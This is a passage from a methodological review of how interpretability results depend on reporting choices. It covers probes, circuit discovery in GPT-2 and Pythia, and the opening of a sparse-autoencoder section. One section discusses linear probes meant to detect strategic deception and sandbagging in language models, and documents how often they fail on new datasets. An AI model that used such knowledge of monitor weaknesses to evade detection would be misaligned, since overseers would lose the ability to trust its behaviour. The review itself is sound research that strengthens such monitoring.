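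Choosing a probe's layer without using the evaluation data takes little extra work. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose its layer by cross-validation on the training set, keeping both halves of each contrasting pair in the same fold, so the choice could not inflate the scores on its evaluation sets. To check such a choice, an outsider needs the selection rule, the layers compared and the data used.

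### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe's high score can come from its own ability to learn the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) offered an early test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "dog", for example, always had tag 17. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

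| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network could have memorised most of its answers. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

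Other researchers agreed that a control was needed but disputed this design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas the control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The control task therefore suits a probe that only memorises, and it does not resemble real language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure includes the effort of learning the task, and the method did not need the careful tuning that selective probes did.

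Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from successive points in a model's written reasoning, to predict whether patching an activation would recover the right answer. Patching worked more often with activations from earlier points, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A control that assigns random tags to words would not have tested for this shortcut, so a report of good selectivity means little unless the paper also describes the control.

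### Black and white, mine and yours

A probe can also be too weak for the chosen labels. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, which was only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

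Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. Their linear probes reached about 75% accuracy with the black and white labels, compared with 99% in the middle layers and 99.6% at best with the new ones.

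A little arithmetic shows how relabelling can have such a large effect. Let *m* be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

c = m × t

If the activations hold *m* and *t* in separate directions, a linear probe can read off *m* but not *c*, because *c* is the product of *m* and *t*, and no weighted sum of the two equals their product. A hidden layer can compute the product, which would explain why the nonlinear probes succeeded with the original labels.

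Nanda and colleagues could make the correction because the model was published, which let them test another coding of the board on the same parameters. They describe their result as adding to the earlier work, not contradicting it. The finding has also held up in other models. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

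The Othello case raises the question of which kinds of probe to try. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that, under some technical conditions, if two models give identical outputs, their final-layer activations differ only by an affine map, which can rotate, stretch, shear and shift them. A good family of probes should therefore contain an equivalent of each of its probes after any such change. Among families with a limited number of adjustable parameters, only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet this requirement, and linear probes are the simplest useful case. A degree-2 probe could have computed the product in the Othello example. On a test of grammatical agreement between separate words, simple degree-2 probes beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points across Pythia models of different sizes. The proof does not cover the penalty λ‖w‖², which changes when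 the activations are stretched.

More flexible probes do not always score higher. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) fitted several kinds of probe to the top layer of a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Over ten datasets, the linear probe averaged 0.719 and a probe with four hidden layers averaged 0.587, probably because it overfitted. A negative result from one kind of probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

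### Deception probes and the 70B result

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), the safety organisation Apollo Research reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes on Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B. The default honest instruction is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and its counterpart replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply after both instructions and train the probe to tell the instructions apart. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. They then test the probe on richer scenarios, such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

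Apollo released the probe's scores for individual responses. In 2026, a researcher posting on an online forum used them to recompute nine published AUROCs and matched all nine exactly. This reproduced the last step, from scores to AUROCs, without running the model or fitting the probe again.

The same researcher then trained new probes on five smaller open models, with one to nine billion parameters. The training data came from three of Apollo's response sets, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. Each probe was trained on one set and tested on the other two. On unseen examples from the training set's own scenario, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. In the 30 tests on a different set, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273, so they usually gave honest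 answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

These results do not refute the 70B result, because the experiments used different models and different training data. The small models processed responses that the 70B model had written. Apollo's probe was trained on instruction pairs, while the new probes were trained on the scenarios themselves. Apollo's figures already measure a kind of transfer, from short factual statements to long scenarios.

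The new results weaken the more general inference that a probe with a high score on one deception dataset has found something common to all deception. The sandbagging set consists of multiple-choice answers, while the role-play set consists of free dialogue. Even probes on the one-billion-parameter model reached AUROCs of 0.99 or more within the sandbagging set, so those probes may have relied on some regularity in the multiple-choice format. Running the full grid of tests on the 70B model would show whether its probes have the same problem.

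*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing Apollo's own recipe on another model. It used Apollo's default instructions with Gemma 2 9B, which wrote its own responses. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. It scored 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs, and averaged 0.689 over ten datasets. The recipe therefore does not transfer reliably to a smaller model, though the smaller model may also sandbag differently.

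Deception probes may generalise less well than probes for other behaviours. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2025) tested probes for eight behaviours and found that AUROC fell most for deception when the domain of the data changed. Kumar trained separate probes on instructed lies, role-play and MASK, and got near-perfect scores within each dataset. When the probes were tested on a dataset they weren't trained on, scores for the largest model ranged from 0.147 to 0.774.

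Kumar also tested whether the probes failed only because each dataset had a different best layer. Retraining them at the best layer for the target dataset did not help on average, but the numbers for this test are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The six transfer scores for the largest model average 0.418 in the main table, while a later summary gives 0.602 for what it describes as the same tests. Both averages indicate poor transfer, but a reader would need the individual results to know which is right.

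High transfer scores can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on true and false answers in one subject and tested it on two others. All six transfer scores were a perfect 1.000. However, every lie came from a prompt with the same role-play template, while every honest answer came from a short direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

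### A change of layer and a change of instruction

Kumar's experiments show that a routine setting, the choice of layer, can strongly affect a main result. A probe at layer 27 of the largest model scored 0.993 on plain text, but its average score fell to 0.485 when the system message asked for one of eight styles, such as pirate talk or sarcasm. Kumar selected the layer again for a later experiment and got layer 34, where a probe trained only on plain text averaged 0.917 over the same eight styles.

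Kumar attributes the difference to the change of layer. That may not be the only cause, because a smaller model's average also rose between the two experiments, from 0.759 to 0.910, and Kumar mentions a new layer only for the largest model.

The difference affects how much improvement to attribute to the proposed remedy. Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. At layer 34, this raised the average from 0.921 to 0.983. A reader who took the layer-27 figure as the starting point would think the improvement was eight times as large.

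Natarajan and colleagues measured the relative importance of several choices directly. They trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of settings and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC went with each setting:

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of training instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
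| Tokens that the probe averages | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A paper that left out only the instructions would therefore have left out the most important detail. However, the percentages depend on the range of options compared. On Gemma, the researchers compared only three layers, and a wider range might have given the layer a larger share. The token options all came from the model's reply or the chat template, which may be why the choice of tokens mattered so much less here than in the compliance audit, where averaging over the prompt caused the damage.

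Natarajan and colleagues also wrote 57 new pairs of instructions with the help of a language model. Some named a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and others varied the wording. The pair that did best on a small validation set raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best deception-specific pair separately for each test dataset raised the average to 0.797 and the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697. Because this second method selects on the test data, Natarajan and colleagues present its result as a ceiling.

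It is hard to tell these differences from a probe's name. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception, and found that they differed mainly in their training data. Some of the "deception" probes were in effect trained on examples of lying. The paper also describes a recipe that later researchers repeated, changing only "untruthful" to "dishonest" in the instructions. Given Natarajan and colleagues' results, researchers need to report even a change this small.

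### Seeds, rounding and regularisation

For any λ above zero, the logistic-regression formula has a single best solution. If the fitting program runs until it finds that solution, the seed for the initial weights doesn't affect the result. A seed can still matter if it determines which examples go into the test set, if the program stops early, or if the probe is a neural network.

The forum researcher's work includes an example of the first kind. On the role-play data, a single random split gave AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the seed, because the test set contained only about 17 honest dialogues. The researcher switched to five-fold cross-validation, which tests every dialogue once, and got 0.9365. This was just below the minimum of 0.94 set in advance, which some single splits had exceeded. The researcher reported the shortfall and continued.

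Papers do not always fix their random seeds. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists the seed for each experiment and where the code sets it. The list shows that the headline runs had no seed for the probe's initial weights. Outsiders cannot recover those weights, but they can see from the list that an exact match is not guaranteed.

To measure how much rounding errors affect probes, Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three open models and tested them under different batch sizes and number formats. On prompts, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. Refitting all the probes from the stored activations with the same seed reproduced every score exactly.

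When the probes ran on text that the models had just generated, however, their verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where rounding had led the model to write different words, and in no more than 0.15% of cases where the words matched. An outsider therefore needs the generated text as well as the prompt to reproduce a score on it.

Rounding can make a badly scaled probe fail. The submitted version of *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* reported that a probe that averages over tokens scored near chance. The probe compared two numbers in the thousands that differed by about 1. In BF16, a compact number format, neighbouring values of that size are 8 to 16 apart, so rounding removed the difference. The researchers corrected the result by switching to FP32. A reader who knew the method but not the number format might have concluded that averaging does not work.

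Some probe results depend little on how strongly the researcher regularises the probe. Biloš and colleagues found that the accuracy of probes on TabPFNv2, a model for tables, rose abruptly between layers 8 and 9. They repeated the fits on 45 datasets with five seeds, setting C, which controls regularisation strength, to 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. The jump appeared at every setting, and its size ranged from 0.291 to 0.321. The choice of regularisation strength is therefore very unlikely to have produced it.

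Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) had a less stable result in *Encoded but Not Decoded*. They used 48 sentences in three languages to study whether models represent who will do something, such as Mary in "John told Mary to leave" and John in "John promised Mary to leave". For one model, Gemma-4 E4B, three seeds gave probe accuracies of 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625, where guessing gives 0.5. The highest and lowest differ by only seven sentences. The main results use the first seed, where the probe's accuracy is higher than the model's own accuracy of 0.562 in answering questions about the sentences. With the second seed, the probe's accuracy is lower than the model's, at least at the layer that did best on average over the three seeds.

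Results for the other six models varied less between seeds, and one model gave 0.625 with all three. Gemma-4's results probably varied for two reasons. Its accuracy is close to guessing, so there may be little for the probe to find. The probes also had no penalty and stopped after 100 passes through the data. With thousands of activation values and only 47 training sentences at a time, many sets of weights can fit the training data perfectly, and the starting point affects which set the program reaches. Biloš and colleagues had more data, a penalty and a much larger effect, so their result should be less sensitive to the starting point.

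Lu and colleagues also showed that a stable probe score can depend on which sentences are withheld from training. Their main test withheld one sentence at a time, so the probe had often seen the same verb in training. All eight German sentences of the "promised" type use the same verb, so a probe could learn that "promised" goes with the first person named without detecting the sentence's structure. When the researchers withheld every sentence with a given verb, a probe on the largest model, Qwen3-14B, still scored 0.944 on the "promised" type, down from 0.958. Probes on the six smaller models, at their best layers, lost much of their accuracy on this type, although three of them had scored above 0.90 on the original test.

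## Circuits: how the choice of intervention, score and threshold changes the mechanism found

Finding a circuit takes more decisions than fitting a probe, because the researcher must intervene on the model while it runs. Finding the widely studied indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small involved all of these decisions.

### From two prompts to a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mark and Lisa went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to" with "Mark". They generated these clean prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of the prompts, and the average difference was 3.56. Reproducing the prompts requires the templates, the word lists and the order of the names,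 because the right name comes first in some sentences and second in others.

The corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. This choice determines what the experiment can detect. The clean and corrupted prompts both call for a name, so a component that only signals that a name comes next has a similar activation in both, and swapping the two activations has little effect. A paper therefore has to publish its corrupted prompts as well as its clean ones.

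Patching measures the importance of one component or connection, *e*. In the notation of Méloux and colleagues, with x the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one, the score is

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

M_e(x) is the activation of *e* on prompt x, and Y(x, m) is the output measure when the model runs on x with the activation of *e* set to m. If the model prefers "Mark" by 3.5 logits on the clean prompt and by 1.2 after patching, the score is −2.3. The output measure could also be a difference in probability or the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of all next tokens have changed. Many automatic methods reverse the direction, running the corrupted prompt and restoring a clean activation. A report has to state the measure, the direction of patching and the text positions patched.

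Wang and colleagues traced the circuit by hand, working backwards from the output and replacing a head's activation only along chosen routes through the model. They found three late heads that copy a name into the output. Four earlier heads steer those three away from the repeated name, "Lisa", and others detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including some helper heads, backup heads and heads that reduce support for the right answer.

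Automatic methods score every connection, or edge, instead. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Computing the scores exactly takes two runs of the model per edge and prompt, so 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs. Researchers therefore usually estimate the scores from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) compares three estimates. Suppose the prompt changes from corrupted to clean in two steps. An activation rises by 1 in the first step, where the gradient is 4, and by 9 in the second, where the gradient is 1.

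- Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the whole change by the gradient at one end: 10 × 4 = 40.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) multiplies the whole change by the average gradient: 10 × 2.5 = 25.
- Conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which Wu and colleagues propose, multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient: 1 × 4 + 9 × 1 = 13.

The same edge could thus rank high under one estimate and low under another. The ranking also depends on the number of steps and on how the researcher combines scores across prompts, for example by mean or median.

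A threshold then turns the scores into a circuit. Some methods keep a fixed number of top-scoring edges. ACDC goes through the edges one by one and removes each edge if doing so changes the output by less than a limit τ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving τ to the next value on the paper's scale changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three.

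Finally, Wang and colleagues checked faithfulness by replacing every head outside their circuit with its average activation on the three-name prompts. The circuit favored the right name by 3.10 logits, compared with 3.56 for the full model, so they reported that it achieved 87% of the model's performance. To repeat this check, a researcher needs to know what value replaced each head and which prompts were used to compute the average.

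A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three copying heads, the preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. The two deteriorated similarly when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09 logits between them, almost as large as the whole effect.

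### Retesting the indirect-object circuit

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other settings. Cutting individual connections gave substantially higher scores than disabling whole heads. Scores were lower when activations were replaced with those from a single corrupted prompt instead of an average, and when the intervention covered every text position instead of only those the circuit specifies. Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger margin over the wrong one than the full model did, while others scored below 0%, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name higher.

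Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so cutting the other connections at those positions comes closest to testing their hypothesis. The median score in that test was well over 100%. Faithfulness was also higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, and it rose steadily with the number of corrupted prompts in the average. Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits.

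Some of these choices have a defensible answer. A circuit defined by connections should be tested by cutting connections, and one defined at particular positions should be tested at those positions. The right replacement value depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Setting activations to zero makes sense if the circuit should include the components that determine that a name comes next, and replacing them with their average makes sense if it should leave those components out.

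The scores also varied widely between prompts. For the middle half of the prompts, they could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues argue that such extremes come mostly from the division in the formula, which takes the change in the circuit's output between the corrupted and the clean prompt and divides it by the change in the full model's output. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio is 21, or 2,100%, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. In their tests on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the worst ratios tended to come from prompts on which the full model's output barely changed, and the difference between the two changes was usually smaller on those prompts.

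On one prompt, the ratio was 0.27 away from its ideal value of 1 for a circuit of 31 edges and around 80 away for a larger circuit. This erratic behavior explains the outliers better than it explains the wide spread among ordinary prompts, and it does not explain why the typical score changes with the kind of ablation.

### How far circuits overlap

The usual way to compare two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either:

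J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If circuit A has edges 1, 2, 3 and 4, and circuit B has edges 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of six distinct edges, so their Jaccard index J is 0.33. The index is sensitive to circuit size. If a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside one of 1,000, their index is only 0.01.

Méloux and colleagues used this index to measure the stability of circuits found with EAP-IG. Their three tasks were identifying indirect objects, making verbs agree with their subjects, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt. They ran them on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the version of that Llama model tuned to follow instructions. Averaged over tasks and models, the results were:

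| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap | Prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the original prompts, with repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets from the same broader source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling the original prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did, which is surprising. Repeated prompts may be part of the reason, because a sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the original prompts and can include a few unusual ones several times. GPT-2's circuits were more stable and more faithful than the Llama models' circuits, so results from GPT-2 may make circuit discovery look more reliable than it is on larger models.

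To test robustness, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on the same data. On the indirect-object task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, they compared each resulting circuit with a median circuit of six edges. One circuit had nine edges and shared just one with the median, an overlap of 0.071. But every circuit in this comparison disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so none explained the behaviour well, and the differences between them are weak evidence about better circuits. The year task provides stronger evidence, because most of its circuits disagreed with the full model on only about 20% of prompts, and their overlap with the median still went as low as 0.086.

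Some of the instability comes from the exact patching scores themselves. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a single edge's score varied widely between prompts, and gradient estimates added noise. Better estimates can therefore reduce the instability but not eliminate it. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts per task and found that CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

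However, circuits with high overlap are not necessarily good. When Méloux and colleagues added strong random noise to the input instead of using corrupted prompts, the circuits became more alike but reproduced the model's behaviour poorly.

Wu and colleagues found that circuits vary with the prompt template, and better scoring does not remove this variation. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared them by template. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them. This need not conflict with the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrases, because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, and an average over several templates can be stable without describing how the model handles any one of them. They also did not paraphrase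 the agreement task.

Models trained with most of their weights set to zero tend to have smaller circuits. Wu and colleagues tested whether this sparsity also makes a model use one circuit for every template. Circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the model may have been reusing the same few components for everything.

### A multiverse of 15,840 specifications

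Mahale's study, from August 2026, is the largest test of how these choices combine. It is a preregistered multiverse analysis of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with every option taken from published code. The seven choices were the discovery objective (7 options), the kind of ablation (7), the corrupted prompts (4), the metric for evaluating the circuit (4), the threshold (3), the prompt variant (2) and the seed (5). Some kinds of ablation don't use corrupted prompts, which reduced the plan to 18,480 specifications. One discovery objective crashed every time, leaving 15,840. Of those, 7,561 each produced a circuit, and in the other 8,279 no circuit met the threshold.

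Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short statement, which said whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale calculated how often two specifications gave different statements. With N specifications, of which n_c give statement *c*, the rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

If six of ten specifications give the result "early" and four give "late", 24 of the 45 possible pairs have different results, so F is 53%. In the study, F was 73.2%, and the highest possible value for nine statements is about 89%.

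The most common conclusion, reached under 41.1% of the specifications, was that a distributed circuit in the early layers handles the task. The second most common, reached under 28.5%, was that a sparse circuit in the late layers does. Two competent analysts could therefore easily have published opposite accounts of where the same model handles the same task.

Mahale then recalculated the disagreement among specifications that shared one setting:

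| Setting held fixed | Remaining disagreement | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 59.4% | 13.8 points |
| Kind of ablation | 70.1% | 3.0 |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% | 3.0 |
| Threshold | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% | 2.2 |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Seed | 73.1% | 0.1 |

The choice of metric matters most, but analysts who agreed on one would still disagree more often than not. The seed, which here selected the prompts, barely matters. Méloux and colleagues did measure an effect of resampling, but both results can hold because they compared individual edges, and many edges can change while most of the circuit stays in the early layers. How much a missing detail matters therefore depends on how specific the claim is. The prompt variant also had a small effect, but two variants are too few to test wording, and Wu and colleagues found large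 differences with more templates.

### Circuit size and the random baseline

The median overlap between two circuits in the multiverse was 4%, which reflects the variety of circuit sizes more than which edges the methods chose. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a difference in size lowers the Jaccard index, which was used to measure overlap. Based on Mahale's counts of circuits at each size, about 47% of all pairs differed in size by a factor of 25 or more. Those pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

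Circuit size also affects the statements. Disagreement fell from 73.2% to 27.5% when only circuits of equal size were compared. When Mahale also dropped size from the statement, leaving only the layers, disagreement was 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold for instability set in advance. This average understates the disagreement among smaller circuits, which ranged from 34% to 58% depending on size, because all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement.

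Interpretability methods can yield plausible explanations even for untrained networks, so a comparison with chance is a basic check. Mahale drew random sets of edges of the same sizes as the discovered circuits and ran them through the same code. At equal size, 42.3% of pairs of random circuits disagreed, compared with 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits, so the discovered circuits carry information about the model. Their advantage came from circuits of up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random circuits agreed more often, but only because a large random selection touches almost every component and always gives much the same statement.

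The study is limited to one model and one task, and its threshold removed specifications unevenly. It discarded 52.3% of them overall, but only 13 of the 3,960 that used comprehensiveness, which measures what happens when the circuit is removed, compared with 3,083 of the 3,960 that used sufficiency, which measures what the circuit can do alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the surviving circuits instead of the planned 25%, which affects every pooled figure. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M but had not run the repeat when the paper appeared.

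### A rule for filing evidence

Mahale's aim was to find out whether circuits could serve as evidence under the EU's rules, which require providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. The paper proposes a test based on the share of specifications that give the commonest statement:

π* = max n_c / N

The statement is stable enough to file with a regulator if π*, the share of specifications that agree on it, is at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. A tolerance of 20% requires 80% agreement, and a tolerance of 5% requires 95%. Agreement on the indirect-object circuit was 41.1%. Mahale also tried vaguer and more detailed statements, for two kinds of reader, and none passed. The best, which had only two possible versions, reached 72.9%.

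To apply the rule, a company would list every setting a competent analyst could defend, cite a published source for each one, and release the code that turns circuits into statements. It would then report the share, the disagreement rate and the number of discarded specifications. The regulator would not have to decide which setting is right.

The rule is still open to manipulation because it gives every specification equal weight. Suppose that four metrics each supply 100 specifications and only one metric supports the company's statement, so π* is at most 25%. If the company lists the favourable metric as 16 minor variants, each with 100 specifications, that maximum rises to 1,600 out of 1,900, or 84%. Requiring a published source for each option limits this but does not prevent it. A high share also shows only that the methods agree, and they could all have the same flaw.

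### Can different circuits compute the same thing?

The main objection to these overlap figures is that two circuits with different edges might perform the same computation. A model can pass the same information along several routes, and a search that needs only one of them may keep a different route each time.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The prompt contains five words, a target word and ten distracting words, then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training text, and added a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The average overlap between circuits from different bands was 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest, and circuits for rare words were larger in four of the five models.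 An analyst who looked only at the edges could have concluded that the model has a separate mechanism for rare words.

The functional tests suggested the opposite. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in every condition and added those found with only one band. The added edges improved accuracy on other bands 97% as much as on their own band in the largest model, and 81% as much in the smallest. Only 1–2% of these band-specific edges appeared in all three runs for their band. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of a full circuit's accuracy. Repeated runs on the same band gave circuits with different edges, but each circuit worked about as well on the other runs' test prompts as on its own.

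They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule. The tests then found differences in both structure and function.

However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while those found with more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The pattern did not recur on a second task, subject–verb agreement.

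The way researchers test a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those that the search rejected. For the edges common to all conditions in the largest model, this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected edges. On the indirect-object circuit, Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they kept only the selected edges. A reader who does not know which test a paper used therefore cannot tell whether its score is too high or too low.

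Mahale's answer to the objection is that the circuits in the multiverse were not interchangeable. Two circuits gave the same verdict, right or wrong, on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015. Kappa compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa near zero means that the circuits did not tend to succeed on the same prompts. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The lowest accuracy was 51%, about what guessing between two names would give, and circuits that perform near chance would not be expected to succeed on the same prompts. The highest was 95%, and at that accuracy a low kappa shows only that the few mistakes fell on different prompts.

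Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the four larger models, where the circuits averaged 88–96% accuracy on their own bands. Two circuits that were each right 88% of the time would agree on 79% of examples by chance, and at 96% accuracy they would agree on 92%. The agreement figures therefore add little evidence that the circuits share a computation. That claim depends on the transfer tests, which cover narrow tasks and one family of models.

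Circuits found with different prompt templates may compute different functions. Wu and colleagues describe patching a circuit from one sentence into another to make the model favour plural verbs, after which the model favoured singular ones instead. This is one example, but it shows why a low overlap cannot be dismissed without testing each circuit on the other's prompts. Even if two equally good circuits perform the same computation, they may not support every claim made about them. If one lies mainly in the early layers and the other in the late layers, the claim that the model does the task in its early layers is still unsupported.

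### Ties, baselines and what to compare

The last step, comparing two circuits, also requires choosing settings. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one in which training had held 75% of the weights at zero. The ten most important attention heads in each model's circuits had an average overlap of 0.666, which looks like good evidence of a shared mechanism.

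Many heads had tied scores, however, and the code broke ties by list order, so it tended to pick the same low-numbered heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the models, circuits and scores were unchanged. Few papers would mention a sorting rule, so an outsider who re-implemented the comparison from a description could easily have got either number.

Sheng and Fu also compared groups of connections instead of heads. The overlap was 0.163, close to the 0.155 from random selection weighted by the scores. High overlap should also be compared with a baseline. When they extracted circuits repeatedly from the same model, the overlap was 0.78–0.80, but the random baseline for the 75%-sparse model was 0.75–0.77.

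Coarser findings held up better. Sheng and Fu compared models whose training before reinforcement learning covered the full curriculum, only proofs with a single rule, or only proofs that combine several rules. They ranked the models by the share of components in their circuits. For each type of circuit, two versions of the extraction gave the same ranking. A ranking can be reproducible even when the individual components are not, so a paper needs to say which it claims is reproducible. Sheng and Fu also ask researchers to report the type of circuit, the extraction rule and threshold, the scoring and tie-breaking rules, and the random baseline.

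Removing components gave clearer evidence about their function than the overlaps did. In the 75%-sparse model, Sheng and Fu removed the components that appeared in circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in circuits for the individual rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. The components therefore matter mainly for combining rules, at least in the one training run where Sheng and Fu tried this. Because the drop varied so much between tasks, reporting only one of the five combined tasks could have made the effect look either large or small.

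## Sparse autoencoders: how seed, training text and dictionary size change the features found

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) come from a separate training run, whereas a circuit study starts with parts the model already has, such as attention heads. Two teams can therefore train SAEs on the same model from the same description and get different features.

### The training objective

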